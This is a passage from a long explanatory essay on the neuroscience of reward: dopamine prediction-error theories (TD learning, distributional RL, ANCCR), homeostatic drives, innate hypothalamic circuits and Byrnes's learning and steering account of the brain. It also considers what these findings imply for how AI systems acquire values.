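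There are some reasons to be cautious about the distributional account. The recordings with seven amounts came from a 2016 study by Neir Eshel and colleagues, who had published them as evidence that dopamine neurons share a common response function. Dabney and colleagues analysed only the firing from 200 to 600 milliseconds after the reward, which leaves out an initial burst that followed every amount. They also reconstructed the range of rewards in the task fairly closely from the neurons' firing, but their method assumes that the firing represents distributional errors. Dudhabhate and Costa describe more recent proposals in which different neurons carry errors about different values or features of a task, so dopamine neurons may differ for other reasons, and their diversity doesn't by itself show that some are optimistic.

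### What this history is a precedent for

The mouse result is more useful as evidence that brains and AI systems can learn in the same way than as validation of distributional reinforcement learning. Engineers adopted the algorithm because it raised scores in video games, and it then led to detailed predictions about real neurons that nobody had thought to test. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson argue that the result also "validates" the algorithm, since the brain, the most intelligent thing we know of, already uses it. But the Atari scores had already shown that the algorithm works, and it isn't obvious what the mouse result adds to that.

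Sutton and Barto built TD learning on a theory of animal learning, so one would expect it to describe animals fairly well, and its earlier match with dopamine is less surprising than it may look. Distributional learning is a better example because its designers were trying to improve AI systems, although the algorithm they improved also came from that theory. Counting only the successes would also be a mistake, because AI researchers have invented many refinements of reinforcement learning and nobody knows what fraction of them the brain uses.

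In both cases, the algorithm came before the discovery in the brain. Theories that use the brain to predict what AI systems will want go in the opposite direction, from the brain to AI. This history offers some support for that approach, because experiments on animals did lead to a good AI algorithm, but it contains no case in which someone used a fact about dopamine neurons to correctly predict what an AI system would come to value.

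The prediction-error account explains very little about what is rewarding. The researchers chose something the animal already wanted, such as juice for a monkey or sugar water for a rat on limited food. The pattern of errors would be the same if the reward were salt or the company of another monkey. Someone could accept these results and still reject the claim that innate circuits determine what a person finds rewarding, which needs separate evidence.

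Still, the way a system learns can affect what it ends up valuing, even if the reward function stays the same. Suppose three children can choose between a cup that always gives 0.6 and the cup that gives 1 or 0. A child who uses the optimistic estimate of 0.75 will gamble, while children who use 0.5 or 0.25 will take the certain 0.6, although all three have had the same rewards. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson leave open how the rest of the brain uses its optimistic and pessimistic signals.

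## The dispute over whether dopamine signals a prediction error

The main rival to the prediction-error account is ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations, pronounced "anchor"), a theory from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. In this theory, an animal learns by looking back from a reward to whatever came before it. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) argues that earlier researchers had tested dopamine only in situations where the two theories predict much the same thing.

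In *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, an essay for the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, Namboodiri gives the example of someone who feels sick soon after eating at a new restaurant, blames the restaurant and avoids it from then on. She didn't need to predict anything when she sat down, because getting sick prompted her to look back for a cause. Jeong and colleagues think looking back in this way takes less effort than constant prediction, since an animal meets far more cues than rewards.

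### How ANCCR works

1. Something meaningful happens. Sugar is innately meaningful to a mouse, and other events become meaningful once the mouse learns that they cause something that already is.
2. The animal looks back. Each cue leaves a fading memory trace, like the eligibility traces in TD learning, and what matters is how strong the trace still is when the reward comes.
3. The animal compares this with the average strength of the trace at all times. A cue that occurs constantly comes before every reward, but that doesn't make it a cause.
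4. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, converts the result into a forecast of how likely the reward is after the cue.
5. The animal combines the backward and forward measures into a "net contingency" and adjusts it for what other cues already explain. Dopamine signals the adjusted number, which indicates whether the current event is itself worth tracing back to a cause.

Once the net contingency between a cue and a reward crosses a threshold, the animal learns that the cue causes the reward. It learns the delay between them separately.

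The backward comparison has a simple form:

$$M_{\text{reward}} \leftarrow M_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,(E - M_{\text{reward}})$$

$$\text{backward contingency} = M_{\text{reward}} - M_{\text{baseline}}$$

E is the strength of the cue's trace when a reward comes, M_reward is its running average over past rewards, and M_baseline is its average over all moments. The bracketed term is also an error, but it concerns how often the cue comes before rewards. ANCCR therefore still includes error-driven learning, and conflicts only with the claim that dopamine carries an error about reward.

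Suppose every trace lasts exactly one minute, so that the averages become simple counts. Over 100 minutes, a child hears the fridge open in 20, and juice comes in 10 of those 20 and at no other time. The fridge opens before every juice and in 20% of all minutes, so the backward contingency is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. By Bayes' rule, multiplying this by the rate of juice divided by the rate of fridge openings, 0.1/0.2, gives a forward contingency of 0.4. Direct counting gives the same answer, because juice comes in 50% of the minutes with the fridge and 10% of all minutes, and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

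Now suppose her grandmother also gives her juice in 10 of the minutes when the fridge stays shut. Opening the fridge still leads to juice half the time, but it now comes before only half of the juices. The backward contingency drops to 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the forward contingency also becomes 0.3.

### Tests meant to separate the two theories

Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests on mice, and the theories make different predictions for each test. They used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a lower region of the striatum where the evidence for prediction errors was strongest.

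In the simplest test, untrained mice received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. TD predicts the largest dopamine response to the first drops, because they are completely unexpected. Instead, the response grew with experience in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they probably didn't have to learn that sugar water was good.

In another test, mice had learned that sugar water came three seconds after a tone began, and the experimenters permanently lengthened the delay to nine seconds. TD predicts a weaker dopamine response to the tone, because the reward is now further away. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, for example, the tone's value would fall from about 0.73 to 0.39. TD also predicts a dip at three seconds, when the expected reward fails to come.

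The mice quickly adjusted their licking to the new delay, but their dopamine response to the tone didn't change significantly, and there was no dip at three seconds. Dopamine did dip in a separate experiment where the reward never came, so the sensor could detect one. ANCCR predicts this pattern because the tone still causes the reward, and nine seconds is still short compared with the time between trials.

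Neither result is decisive by itself. A TD learner also stops showing the dip once it has learned the new delay, so the missing dip counts against TD only to the extent that the mice hadn't yet learned that delay. The predicted drop in the response to the tone depends on the discount factor. At 0.99 per second, the tone's value would fall only from 0.97 to 0.91, which would be hard to detect.

Several other tests also went against standard TD:

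| Situation | Standard TD prediction | Result in mice |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar water comes at random, after short or long gaps | Weaker response after a long gap | Stronger response after a long gap |
| A tone starts to predict sugar water | Dopamine response to the tone and licking develop together | Dopamine response appears long before the licking |
| Sugar water stops following the tone | Response to the tone falls to zero as licking stops | Response stays positive well after licking stops |
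| A second tone sounds before the first tone's reward arrives | Dip at the second tone | Smaller burst at the second tone |
| Two cues come in sequence before the reward | Response grows first at the later cue | Responses to both cues grow together |

Jeong and colleagues also used light to inhibit dopamine neurons between the second of two cues and the reward. Their TD simulation learned nothing under these conditions, but every mouse learned the task and developed a positive dopamine response to the first cue. This result is harder to reconcile with TD than a dopamine response of the wrong size, because it concerns dopamine's role in learning.

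The experimental evidence itself conflicts on one point. TD predicts that dopamine activity will move gradually back from the reward to the cue during learning. Jeong and colleagues found no such movement, but another team had reported it earlier the same year.

### Dopamine ramps

In some tasks, dopamine rises steadily as an animal gets closer to a reward. If dopamine signals the prediction error in plain TD, this ramp cannot persist in a well-trained animal, because learning removes any error that recurs at the same point in every trial.

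Some researchers therefore think that ramping dopamine represents value itself and motivates the animal to keep going. Others still interpret the ramps as prediction errors and propose reasons why the errors never disappear. The animal might partly forget the values between trials, for example, or it might be unsure how close it is to the reward and keep correcting its estimate from what it sees. Another proposal is that ramps reflect how much the animal's own actions cause the reward.

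In 2020, Kim and colleagues tested whether dopamine follows value or the change in value. Mice moved through a virtual corridor towards a reward, and the experimenters sometimes teleported them closer to it or farther away. If dopamine represented value, it should stay high after a forward jump. *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay in The Transmitter by the head of the group that ran the experiment, reports that dopamine rose only briefly after forward jumps and fell briefly after backward ones. This fits a TD error better than value. Jeong and colleagues claim that ANCCR reproduces these results, but Kim's group examined the output of Jeong's code and disagrees.

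ANCCR explains a dopamine ramp by how quickly the animal's memory traces fade. If they fade quickly, cues close to the reward look like better causes than earlier ones, so dopamine rises from cue to cue. Under the theory, traces should fade faster when rewards come often, since it makes little sense to search far back for the cause of something that happens every few seconds.

In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues tested this with an eight-second tone that either stayed the same or changed pitch as the reward approached. The gap between trials averaged either 8 or 55 seconds. Dopamine ramps appeared only when the gaps were short and the tone changed pitch. They began on the first day of that condition and disappeared on the first day after it, and they tended to be weaker after longer gaps. In a virtual corridor, mice also showed ramps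 only with short gaps, though the change took longer.

The mice licked about as much in trials with ramps as in trials without, which is evidence against a simple motivational explanation. Floeder and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design the study to decide between theories. A value account could explain the ramps if short gaps made mice discount the future more steeply, while one TD account would require them to discount it less steeply. Neither account offers an obvious explanation for why discounting would change. ANCCR predicted the effect of the gaps in advance, but its simulation predicted a negative response to the start of the tone when gaps were short, and the actual response was positive.

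### Learning by time instead of trials

ANCCR also led to a surprising prediction about the speed of learning. In the preprint *Few-shot learning*, Burke, Jeong and colleagues (2023) trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a short tone. One group had 50 trials a day, about 60 seconds apart, and the other had six, about 600 seconds apart.

Mice with the short gaps needed 94 trials on average before they began licking at the tone, while mice with the long gaps needed about nine. Multiplying the number of trials by the gap length gives roughly an hour and a half of training for each group. Dopamine responses to the tone began after about 36 trials in the short-gap group and fewer than four in the long-gap group. A third group had the short gaps but only six trials a day, and it needed as many trials to learn as the first short-gap group. Having fewer tones per day therefore doesn't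 alone explain why the long-gap mice learned in fewer trials.

TD can explain why lengthening the gaps between trials helps learning when they are short, but not why it should still help when they are already 48 times as long as the trial. In the preprint's TD simulation, learning took 92 trials with the shorter gaps and 91.5 with the longer ones. In its ANCCR simulation, learning took 126 trials with the shorter gaps and 12 with the longer ones.

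The peer-reviewed study, published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026, used 101 mice. *Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that learning to fear a tone before a mild shock scaled in the same way. In another version, the tone came every 60 seconds, but sugar water followed it only 10 to 50% of the time. Dopamine responses developed after far fewer rewards than in mice that got sugar water after every tone, which suggests that time between rewards matters more than time between tones. The rule tended not to hold when rewards were an hour apart.

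Namboodiri told Dolan that he had expected the first experiments to refute the prediction, which makes the result more impressive than a fit to known data. It is also the hardest of these findings to explain using TD with a fixed step size. A TD model could reproduce it if the step size grew in proportion to the time between rewards, but the standard theory doesn't explain why it should.

### Extra rewards, with and without a warning

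The most direct challenge to ANCCR resembles the grandmother's juice example. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), Qian, Burrell and colleagues taught mice that one smell meant a 75% chance of water. They then gave one group extra water without warning, on trials that had previously been blank, and gave another group the same extra water after a new smell.

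In both groups, water still followed the original smell 75% of the time, but it now also came on 50% of the trials without that smell. Qian and colleagues calculate contingency as the difference between these rates, so it fell from 0.75 to 0.25 in both groups. Contingency alone therefore predicts the same change in behaviour for both.

The mice that got water without warning licked less at the original smell, and their dopamine response to it fell. The mice that got a warning smell kept licking as before. Qian and colleagues describe the dopamine response in this second group as unchanged in their abstract, but their results show a smaller, statistically significant drop. They measured dopamine in only eight mice from the first group and five from the second.

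TD explains the difference by what the mouse expects just before the smell. The dopamine response reflects the jump in value when the smell arrives. Suppose the smell has a value of 0.6 and waiting has a value of 0.1, so that the jump is 0.5. If water can arrive at any moment, waiting might be worth 0.3, and the jump shrinks to 0.3. If a warning smell always comes first, the extra water is still a few seconds away, and discounting might leave waiting worth only 0.15. The jump is then 0.45. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

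The explanation depends on how the model represents the gap between trials. A TD model with no states for the gap predicts no change in either group, while a model that times the gap perfectly predicts a similar drop in both. Qian and colleagues got the best results from a model with two states, one for the early part of the gap and one for the later part, when a new trial could start. As time passes, this model assigns a higher probability to being in the later state. Real mice behaved similarly. After a smell that meant no water, mice in the group that got water without warning stopped licking and then slowly started again.

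Qian and colleagues also trained small neural networks with the TD error, giving them only the smells and rewards that the mice had received. The networks developed similar states without anyone specifying them. This makes the two-state model less arbitrary, although the training method isn't biologically realistic.

They then tried about 21,000 combinations of settings for ANCCR, and none reproduced the results. ANCCR starts by comparing rates of events, and these are nearly the same whether or not a smell announces the extra water. Changing the settings can't restore a difference that this first step has removed. The failure is strong evidence against ANCCR in its published form, but it doesn't explain why learning speeds up when rewards are farther apart.

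### A circuit that approximates the TD calculation

In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, a preprint from the same Harvard laboratory as Qian's study, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked for the calculation in the brain rather than comparing models of a whole task. In mice with no training on the task, they used light to activate neurons in the nucleus accumbens that have the D1 dopamine receptor. They activated these neurons in seven patterns and measured the effect on dopamine.

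If the activity of the D1 neurons represents value, TD predicts a burst of dopamine when the activity starts and a dip when it stops. It also makes a less obvious prediction. While value stays constant and no reward comes, the error is:

$$\delta = \gamma V - V = -(1-\gamma)V$$

This is negative whenever γ is below 1, so dopamine should settle below its usual level during steady activity. A signal that reflected only the rate of change would return to its usual level instead. Campbell and colleagues found the burst, the dip and the lower steady level. They estimated γ from the recordings at 0.53 per second, close to one earlier estimate of 0.56, although another study found about 0.9.

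The burst was surprising because D1 neurons inhibit the cells they connect to. The effect probably passes through other inhibitory neurons, but Campbell and colleagues haven't identified the exact route.

To test whether dopamine could also train this circuit, they repeatedly presented mice with a smell and then activated dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens instead of giving a real reward. The D1 neurons gradually responded more strongly to the smell. Dopamine neurons developed a burst at the smell and a dip when the stimulation didn't follow, but both were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. The stimulation may have been too limited, or it may have lacked something that natural rewards involve.

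An experiment with real water supports the same account. When the researchers temporarily silenced the nucleus accumbens, the dopamine response to a smell that predicted water weakened, and the response to the predicted water grew stronger. The response to unpredicted water didn't change. These results would be expected if the nucleus accumbens helps supply the prediction that dopamine neurons compare with the reward.

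In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026), the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw says the study strengthens the prediction-error model. Namboodiri replies that it doesn't "totally rule out" ANCCR, which he says also involves a difference between current and previous value. Kauê Costa, who also wasn't involved in the study, points out that the researchers haven't shown that stimulating the circuit changes an animal's choices. The mice were also awake, so other brain regions could have contributed.

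### Whether any result could refute TD

Namboodiri objects more broadly that TD is a family of models, which no experiment can refute as a whole. TD leaves the choice of states open, so a defender can respond to each failure by choosing a different set of states. He says that no single version explains all the results cited in TD's favour, and that some colleagues have told him to treat it as a "framework" instead of a testable theory. He worries that the field will stagnate if researchers credit the whole family with every success but reject only one version after each failure.

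The defence in The Transmitter compares TD to the ideal gas law, which is useful even though real gases don't obey it exactly. This doesn't really answer Namboodiri, because a useful approximation still needs to make predictions that can fail. The essay's better reply is that researchers should test properties shared by all versions of TD. In every version, the error includes the difference between successive values, so a sudden change in value should produce a brief change in dopamine, a prediction that the teleport experiment tested.

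Namboodiri is right that choosing the states after seeing the data makes a good fit less convincing. But Qian and colleagues also rejected several versions of TD, which shows that experiments can refute particular ones. Campbell and colleagues avoided much of the problem by controlling the activity of the D1 neurons directly, so they didn't have to guess which states the mice used. They still had to assume that this activity represents value.

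ANCCR has some of the same flexibility. Qian and colleagues count twelve adjustable parameters in it. In Burke's preprint, the memory trace had a time constant of 200 seconds for both groups, while Floeder and colleagues set it to one-fifth of the average time between rewards. According to the defence of TD, ANCCR also needs extra assumptions to explain why dopamine dips further when a missing reward had a 90% chance of arriving than when it had a 10% chance.

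Researchers can reject standard TD without accepting ANCCR. In *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024) criticise TD models for assuming that the brain has a fixed representation of time for each cue, and propose a third theory, FLEX.

### What would decide the dispute

The dispute is about both what dopamine signals from moment to moment and how the brain changes its predictions after a reward. Campbell's circuit and the teleport experiment support TD's account of the signal. Burke's results are a serious problem for standard TD's account of how predictions change, and Qian's are a serious problem for ANCCR on both questions. A theory that combined a TD-like signal with a learning rate set by the time between rewards might fit more of the evidence than either TD or ANCCR, but nobody in this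 exchange has tested such a theory against all of these results.

Experimenters could test Qian and colleagues' model fairly easily by shortening the time between the warning smell and the extra water. The model predicts that the response to the original smell would fall further, because waiting for a trial would become more valuable. ANCCR should predict little change, because the rates of the events would stay almost the same.

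A more informative experiment would repeat the change from three to nine seconds while recording both the D1 neurons and dopamine. Campbell and colleagues have already estimated how D1 activity is converted into dopamine activity. Researchers could use that estimate to predict the dopamine response at each moment without assuming a set of states for the mice. If the prediction matched the recordings, Jeong's result would count against the assumed states, not the error signal. If it failed, it would cast serious doubt on the TD account in the part of the brain where that account has the most support.

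That would still not settle which learning rule is correct, because D1 neurons could acquire their activity in more than one way. To test the rule, both sides would have to fix their models' settings in advance and predict how many rewards mice need to learn at several new intervals, including the hour-long ones where the scaling no longer holds. It would help if a third laboratory ran the experiment, since most of the evidence described here for each theory comes from the group that favours it.

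## Innate drives as the source of reward

TD learning and ANCCR both assume that a mouse finds sugar water rewarding. No programmer writes a mouse's reward function, so something in its body and brain must make sugar water rewarding.

### Reward as a return to balance

Behaviourists risked going in a circle here, since they said that animals seek reward and defined reward as whatever animals seek. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the body instead. An animal has to keep its temperature, water and blood sugar close to certain levels, or set points. They call the distance from the set point the drive, and define reward as the amount by which an outcome reduces it:

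$$r = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

H is the body's state before the outcome, K is the change the outcome makes, and D is the drive. Suppose a child's set point for water is 100 and a drink adds 20. If her level is 60, the drink cuts her distance from the set point from 40 to 20, and the reward is +20. If her level is already 95, the drink raises it to 115, so the distance grows from 5 to 15 and the reward is −10.

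In this simple version, the drink is worth 20 at both level 60 and level 40, but rats work harder for food when they are hungrier. Keramati and Gutkin therefore let the drive grow faster than the distance. If the drive is the square of the distance, the drink is worth 40² − 20² = 1,200 at level 60 and 60² − 40² = 2,000 at level 40. With suitable settings, an urgent need also makes other rewards smaller, which fits the finding that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

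They also prove that an animal that maximizes its discounted reward will minimize its discounted deviations from the set point. The discounting is essential. In the simple version, an animal that goes straight from 60 to 100 and stays there earns 40. One that first sinks to 20 and then recovers to 100 earns −40 and then +80, which also comes to 40. Without discounting, nearly dying of thirst on the way doesn't reduce the animal's total reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second route earns only −40 + 72 = 32.

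Older drive theories had trouble explaining why animals act before they need anything. In a 1980 experiment, rats received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. The alcohol initially lowered their body temperature, but this effect faded over eight days. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animal learns to warm itself at the cue because this prevents a larger deviation from its normal temperature later.

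Another experiment shows that the brain assigns reward before it can measure the benefit. Thirsty animals could peck a key for water, which went into the mouth in one group and straight into the stomach in the other. Only the first group learned to peck the key, although water by either route satisfied thirst equally well. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the brain uses taste and feel as a proxy to estimate what a drink will do for the body, and treats the estimate as the reward. This would explain why dopamine neurons respond to food long before the animal digests it, and why animals like saccharin, which tastes like food but supplies no energy.

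The theory covers only rewards that correspond to a regulated bodily quantity, and Keramati and Gutkin call social rewards and novelty a key challenge for it. Social contact may have something like a set point. Asterisk describes work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard on circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when mice are reunited, much as thirst increases drinking.

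### Circuits for hunger, parenting and faces

The hypothalamus has the inputs such a system would need. Its arcuate nucleus, a small group of cells, senses hormones that indicate how much fat and sugar the body has and how hungry it is. Other hypothalamic neurons, which release the chemical orexin, respond to these signals and excite dopamine neurons in the midbrain. The theory requires such a connection, but the connection doesn't show that the brain computes a difference between two distances.

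Experimenters have also activated one group of neurons in this region, in the arcuate nucleus. Mice that had just eaten started eating again, and mice learned to avoid places where these neurons had been activated. This avoidance suggests that the neurons' activity is itself aversive, as the theory requires of a drive.

Other groups of cells control social behaviour. Male mice without young of their own often attack pups, but activating certain neurons at the front of the hypothalamus makes them groom the pups instead. Activating a different group makes a male attack a female, or even an inflated glove. These results are good evidence that the genome can build circuits for specific social behaviours, but weaker evidence about reward, because a circuit could trigger an attack without making the mouse want to fight.

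Human newborns have at least one innate social bias. In 1991, John Morton and Mark Johnson reviewed evidence that babies less than an hour old turn further to follow a face-like pattern than one with the same features scrambled. They proposed that a simple mechanism present at birth directs the baby's attention to faces, and that the cortex then learns about faces from what the baby looks at.

Filial imprinting in birds similarly combines an innate tendency with learning. A newly hatched chick follows a conspicuous moving object, learns what it looks like and stays close to it. The object is normally the hen, but it can be a person or a box. The innate tendency can be this crude because the hen is nearly always the thing that moves in a normal nest. However, the newborn experiments measured only whether babies follow a face with their eyes, which isn't the same as wanting company.

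### Where the brain's cell types are

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons into thousands of types by the genes they use. The greatest diversity of types is deep in the brain, in the hypothalamus, the brainstem and some neighbouring structures, even though the cortex has so many neurons and does such complicated things. Different parts of the cortex reuse largely the same types, while most small regions of the hypothalamus and brainstem have their own.

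Chen and Macosko draw on Byrnes's division of the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. A general learning algorithm can grow by adding more copies of the same parts, but an innate reaction needs its own wiring because it has to connect particular inputs to particular outputs without practice. Chen and Macosko compare the innate circuits to the part of a company's software that handles tax rules, where programmers have to write out each special case.

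The finding about cell types is better supported than the explanation for it. One of Chen and Macosko's examples is swallowing, which requires the brainstem to coordinate dozens of muscles while keeping food out of the airway. If much of the diversity serves tasks like that, we can learn little from it about how complicated the reward function is. They also cite rodent experiments in which activating specific groups of cells produces thirst, itch, nausea or something like social isolation, but nobody has worked out what share of the cell types have this kind of role. Their article is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and in it they thank Byrnes for inspiring the concept and helping with the writing, so it isn't independent support for his theory.

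### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

A reward function that depends on the body's state can change overnight. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested whether desires change with it. They put a tube into the mouth of each of 12 rats. Whenever one lever slid out of the wall, the tube delivered water about three times as salty as the sea. A second lever was paired with sugar water, and a third with nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever when it appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

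Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with drugs that produce the signals of severe salt deficiency, a condition these laboratory rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without salt water. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it, sniffed it and chewed on it. Their interest in the other levers didn't change. Later that day they got the salt water again, and their mouth movements now showed mostly pleasure. When their salt levels had returned to normal several days later, the salt lever lost much of its attraction.

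TD learning as described so far can't produce this. It stores a single number for the lever, say −1, and changes it only after a prediction error. The rats had not encountered the lever or the salt water since the injection, so the number should still have been −1 when the lever appeared. Adding the body's state to the algorithm doesn't help much. "Lever out while short of salt" would then be a new state, with either the starting value of 0 or a negative value carried over from similar states, and neither would make a rat run up to the lever and chew it.

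A learned model of the world isn't enough either, because a rat that has learned "the lever leads to salt" and "salt is disgusting" will still stay away. The rats must have remembered which taste the lever predicted and re-evaluated it in their new condition. In the formula for the drink, suppose the set point for sodium is 100 and the salt water adds 20. The reward is then −20 at a sodium level of 100, but +20 at a level of 60. A brain that stored only the −20 would be wrong at the lower level, but storing the expected taste could let it get the reward right on the first try.

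Twelve rats is a small sample, but nearly all changed their behaviour, and earlier experiments had similar results. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes rats that drank a bitter or sour liquid once they were short of salt, because the experimenters had previously mixed that flavour with salt.

The immediate attraction to a cue that predicts salt may not extend to trained actions. Robinson and Berridge point out that in other studies, rats newly short of salt did not perform an action that had earlier produced salt until they had tasted it while deprived. Berridge explains the effect through incentive salience, a theory of what dopamine does. Byrnes has found it hard to explain. He now says his earlier post, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, is full of mistakes and refers readers to *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt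 Experiment* (2024), which compares the result with an experiment that seems to contradict it.

Dopamine's part in salt appetite is also uncertain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that midbrain dopamine neurons respond differently to the taste of salt when an animal is short of it. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens didn't change the animals' appetite for salt.

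The experiment weakens a simple version of the argument from brains to AI systems, in which past rewards fully determine what a learner wants. The rats wanted salt even though all their experiences with it had been bad. If an AI system's reward function changed after training, the system would not show this effect unless its designers had given it a way to apply the new function to outcomes it only expects.

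### Rewarding what the genome can't locate

Taste nerves follow much the same routes in every rat, so the genome can specify a circuit that makes a salty taste rewarding when sodium is low. People can also worry about debt, but they learn what debt is from experiences such as reading bank letters and talking to others. The cortical neurons that come to represent it differ even between sisters, so the genome can't specify in advance which neurons an innate circuit should respond to.

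Alex Turner bases a general argument on this access problem in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He thinks the genome can't directly detect, for example, whether a person believes somebody has higher status than she does, or whether she is thinking about reality or fiction. The genome can specify responses to the senses, because their connections are in predictable places. It could connect a detector for cute faces to the cells that carry signals out of the eye, and have reward released when the detector fires. Turner concludes that the genome hardcodes fairly simple machinery, and that complicated human values come from this machinery together with learning.

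The simplest way around the problem uses timing. Suppose innate circuits give a child a reward when she sees a smile or feels a hug. Her friend is often there when this happens, so the neurons that represent the friend are active when the reward comes, and TD learning raises the friend's value. The genome doesn't have to specify which neurons those are. This works only for things that reliably come with some innate cue, and it's harder to say what the cue would be for debt. Debt is probably linked to one by a long chain of learned associations, perhaps through other people's disapproval or the fear of losing a home.

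Innate cues can also teach concepts without providing a reward. In 2012, Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman built a computer model that starts with a detector for one object making another move. As Asterisk explains, the model labels the likely cause of the movement as a "hand". It then learns to tell where people are looking by assuming that they tend to look at their own hands. A crude starting signal leads to a useful social skill, though the model shows only that babies could learn this way.

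Byrnes proposes a more direct route, in which learned predictors he calls thought assessors let innate circuits react to a thought. Another possibility is that concepts form in roughly predictable places. Most people, for example, have a cortical area specialised for faces in about the same location. But knowing where that area is isn't enough to identify which of its neurons represent a particular friend.

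*The heritability of human values* criticises shard theory, which relies on Turner's argument, by citing evidence that genes contribute to differences in people's values. This evidence is compatible with the access problem, because genes can influence what a person ends up valuing without specifying it. Mathematical ability, for example, is partly heritable, though evolution presumably didn't build a circuit for algebra. Genes can affect values indirectly by altering how fast a person learns or how strongly she reacts to other people.

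Turner seems right that the genome can't locate the neurons for debt, but many crude innate detectors, each tied to a different reaction, could still add up to a very complicated reward function. Chen and Macosko's interpretation supports this possibility. The degree of complexity matters to anyone who hopes to copy the human reward function, because a few simple signals might fit on a page of code, while thousands of special cases would take neuroscientists decades to find. AI designers also face a version of the access problem. They can easily reward a program for passing a test, but before training they don't know which parts of the network will represent honesty. Unlike evolution, they can at least examine the network afterwards.

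### Goals that people choose for themselves

Some researchers think that a list of innate rewards, however long, leaves out an important part of what motivates people. In *Where does value come from?* (2019), Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield asked what sets the reward function in nature, where no experimenter assigns rewards. They suggested that animals compare their current state with a desired one on several dimensions and act to reduce the distance. This resembles the homeostatic theory, but the desired state could also be one for which the body has no set point, such as having finished a novel.

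Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a rule for how an agent might choose such goals. In his model, the agent picks a goal and gives itself a reward of 1 for reaching it. To choose between goals, it uses the prediction error it expects from pursuing each one:

$$U = V - \hat V$$

V is the value the agent would actually obtain by pursuing the goal, and V̂ is its current estimate of that value. Suppose a girl can already ride a bicycle, so V and V̂ are both 0.9 and U is 0. For flying by flapping her arms, V and V̂ are both 0, so U is also 0. If juggling has a V̂ of 0.2 but she could reach 0.6 with practice, U is 0.4, and she takes up juggling. Once she has mastered it, V̂ rises to 0.6, U falls to 0, and she looks for something else to do. She can't raise U by declaring everything rewarding, because V̂ would rise along with V.

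Gershman cites experiments by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz with four- and five-year-olds. The children could take a pencil within easy reach on a wall or jump for a higher one. Most took an easy one when the experimenter asked for a pencil, but they tended to jump when she suggested playing a game to get one. In another test, the children walked straight to a box of stickers if asked to fetch them, but most followed a spiral path on the floor if asked to play.

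These examples show that people pursue goals no innate circuit could have specified, but such goals could still have an innate source. An innate reward for play or for improving at something would explain the jumping children just as well, and the children may have inferred from an adult's suggestion of a game that getting the easy pencil wasn't the point. Gershman concedes that his model can be rewritten as ordinary reinforcement learning by including the agent's own state in the description of its situation, and that it isn't yet a practical algorithm. One unsolved problem is that the girl has to anticipate how well juggling would go before she has learned to juggle.

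His rule for choosing goals probably also comes from the genome. If so, innate circuits still set the reward, but they reward progress of any kind as well as particular things such as food or company. That would make learned values much harder to predict. Someone who knew all of a child's innate drives might correctly predict that she will like sugar and dislike being alone, but couldn't tell whether she'll take up juggling or chess. An AI system built with a similar rule could choose goals that appear nowhere in its reward function, and its designers would need to know what it had already mastered to guess what it would try next.

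## Byrnes's account of a learning brain steered by innate circuits

Byrnes's account of the brain tries to explain how people come to want things that no innate circuit represents, such as learning to juggle or paying off debts. It divides the brain into a large Learning Subsystem, which starts life with no useful content, and a small Steering Subsystem, which holds innate reactions and supplies the reward.

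### The parts that learn from scratch

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a chapter of his series last revised in January 2026, Byrnes estimates that over 90% of the human brain by volume "learns from scratch". This includes the cortex and striatum, which make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement and makes up about another 10%. He originally estimated 96%, but lowered the figure after deciding that the thalamus and the pallidum, two smaller structures deep in the brain, don't clearly belong in the group.

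Byrnes says a part of the brain learns from scratch if its signals at first help the animal no more often than random signals would, and become useful only as the animal learns. A neural network with random starting weights fits this definition, and so does a blank flash drive.

The genome can still contribute a great deal, including the learning rule, the large-scale wiring between areas, and settings such as how fast each area learns. Byrnes would apply the term "learning from scratch" even to a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms, as long as each one started without useful content.

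Behaviour that an animal learns from scratch can look innate. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem recognises a good song but contains no instructions for singing one. The bird could learn the song by trial and error, with the brainstem rewarding each improvement. Every bird of the species might end up with much the same song, so a biologist would call it innate. Real songbirds do have dopamine neurons whose signals resemble a reward for singing well.

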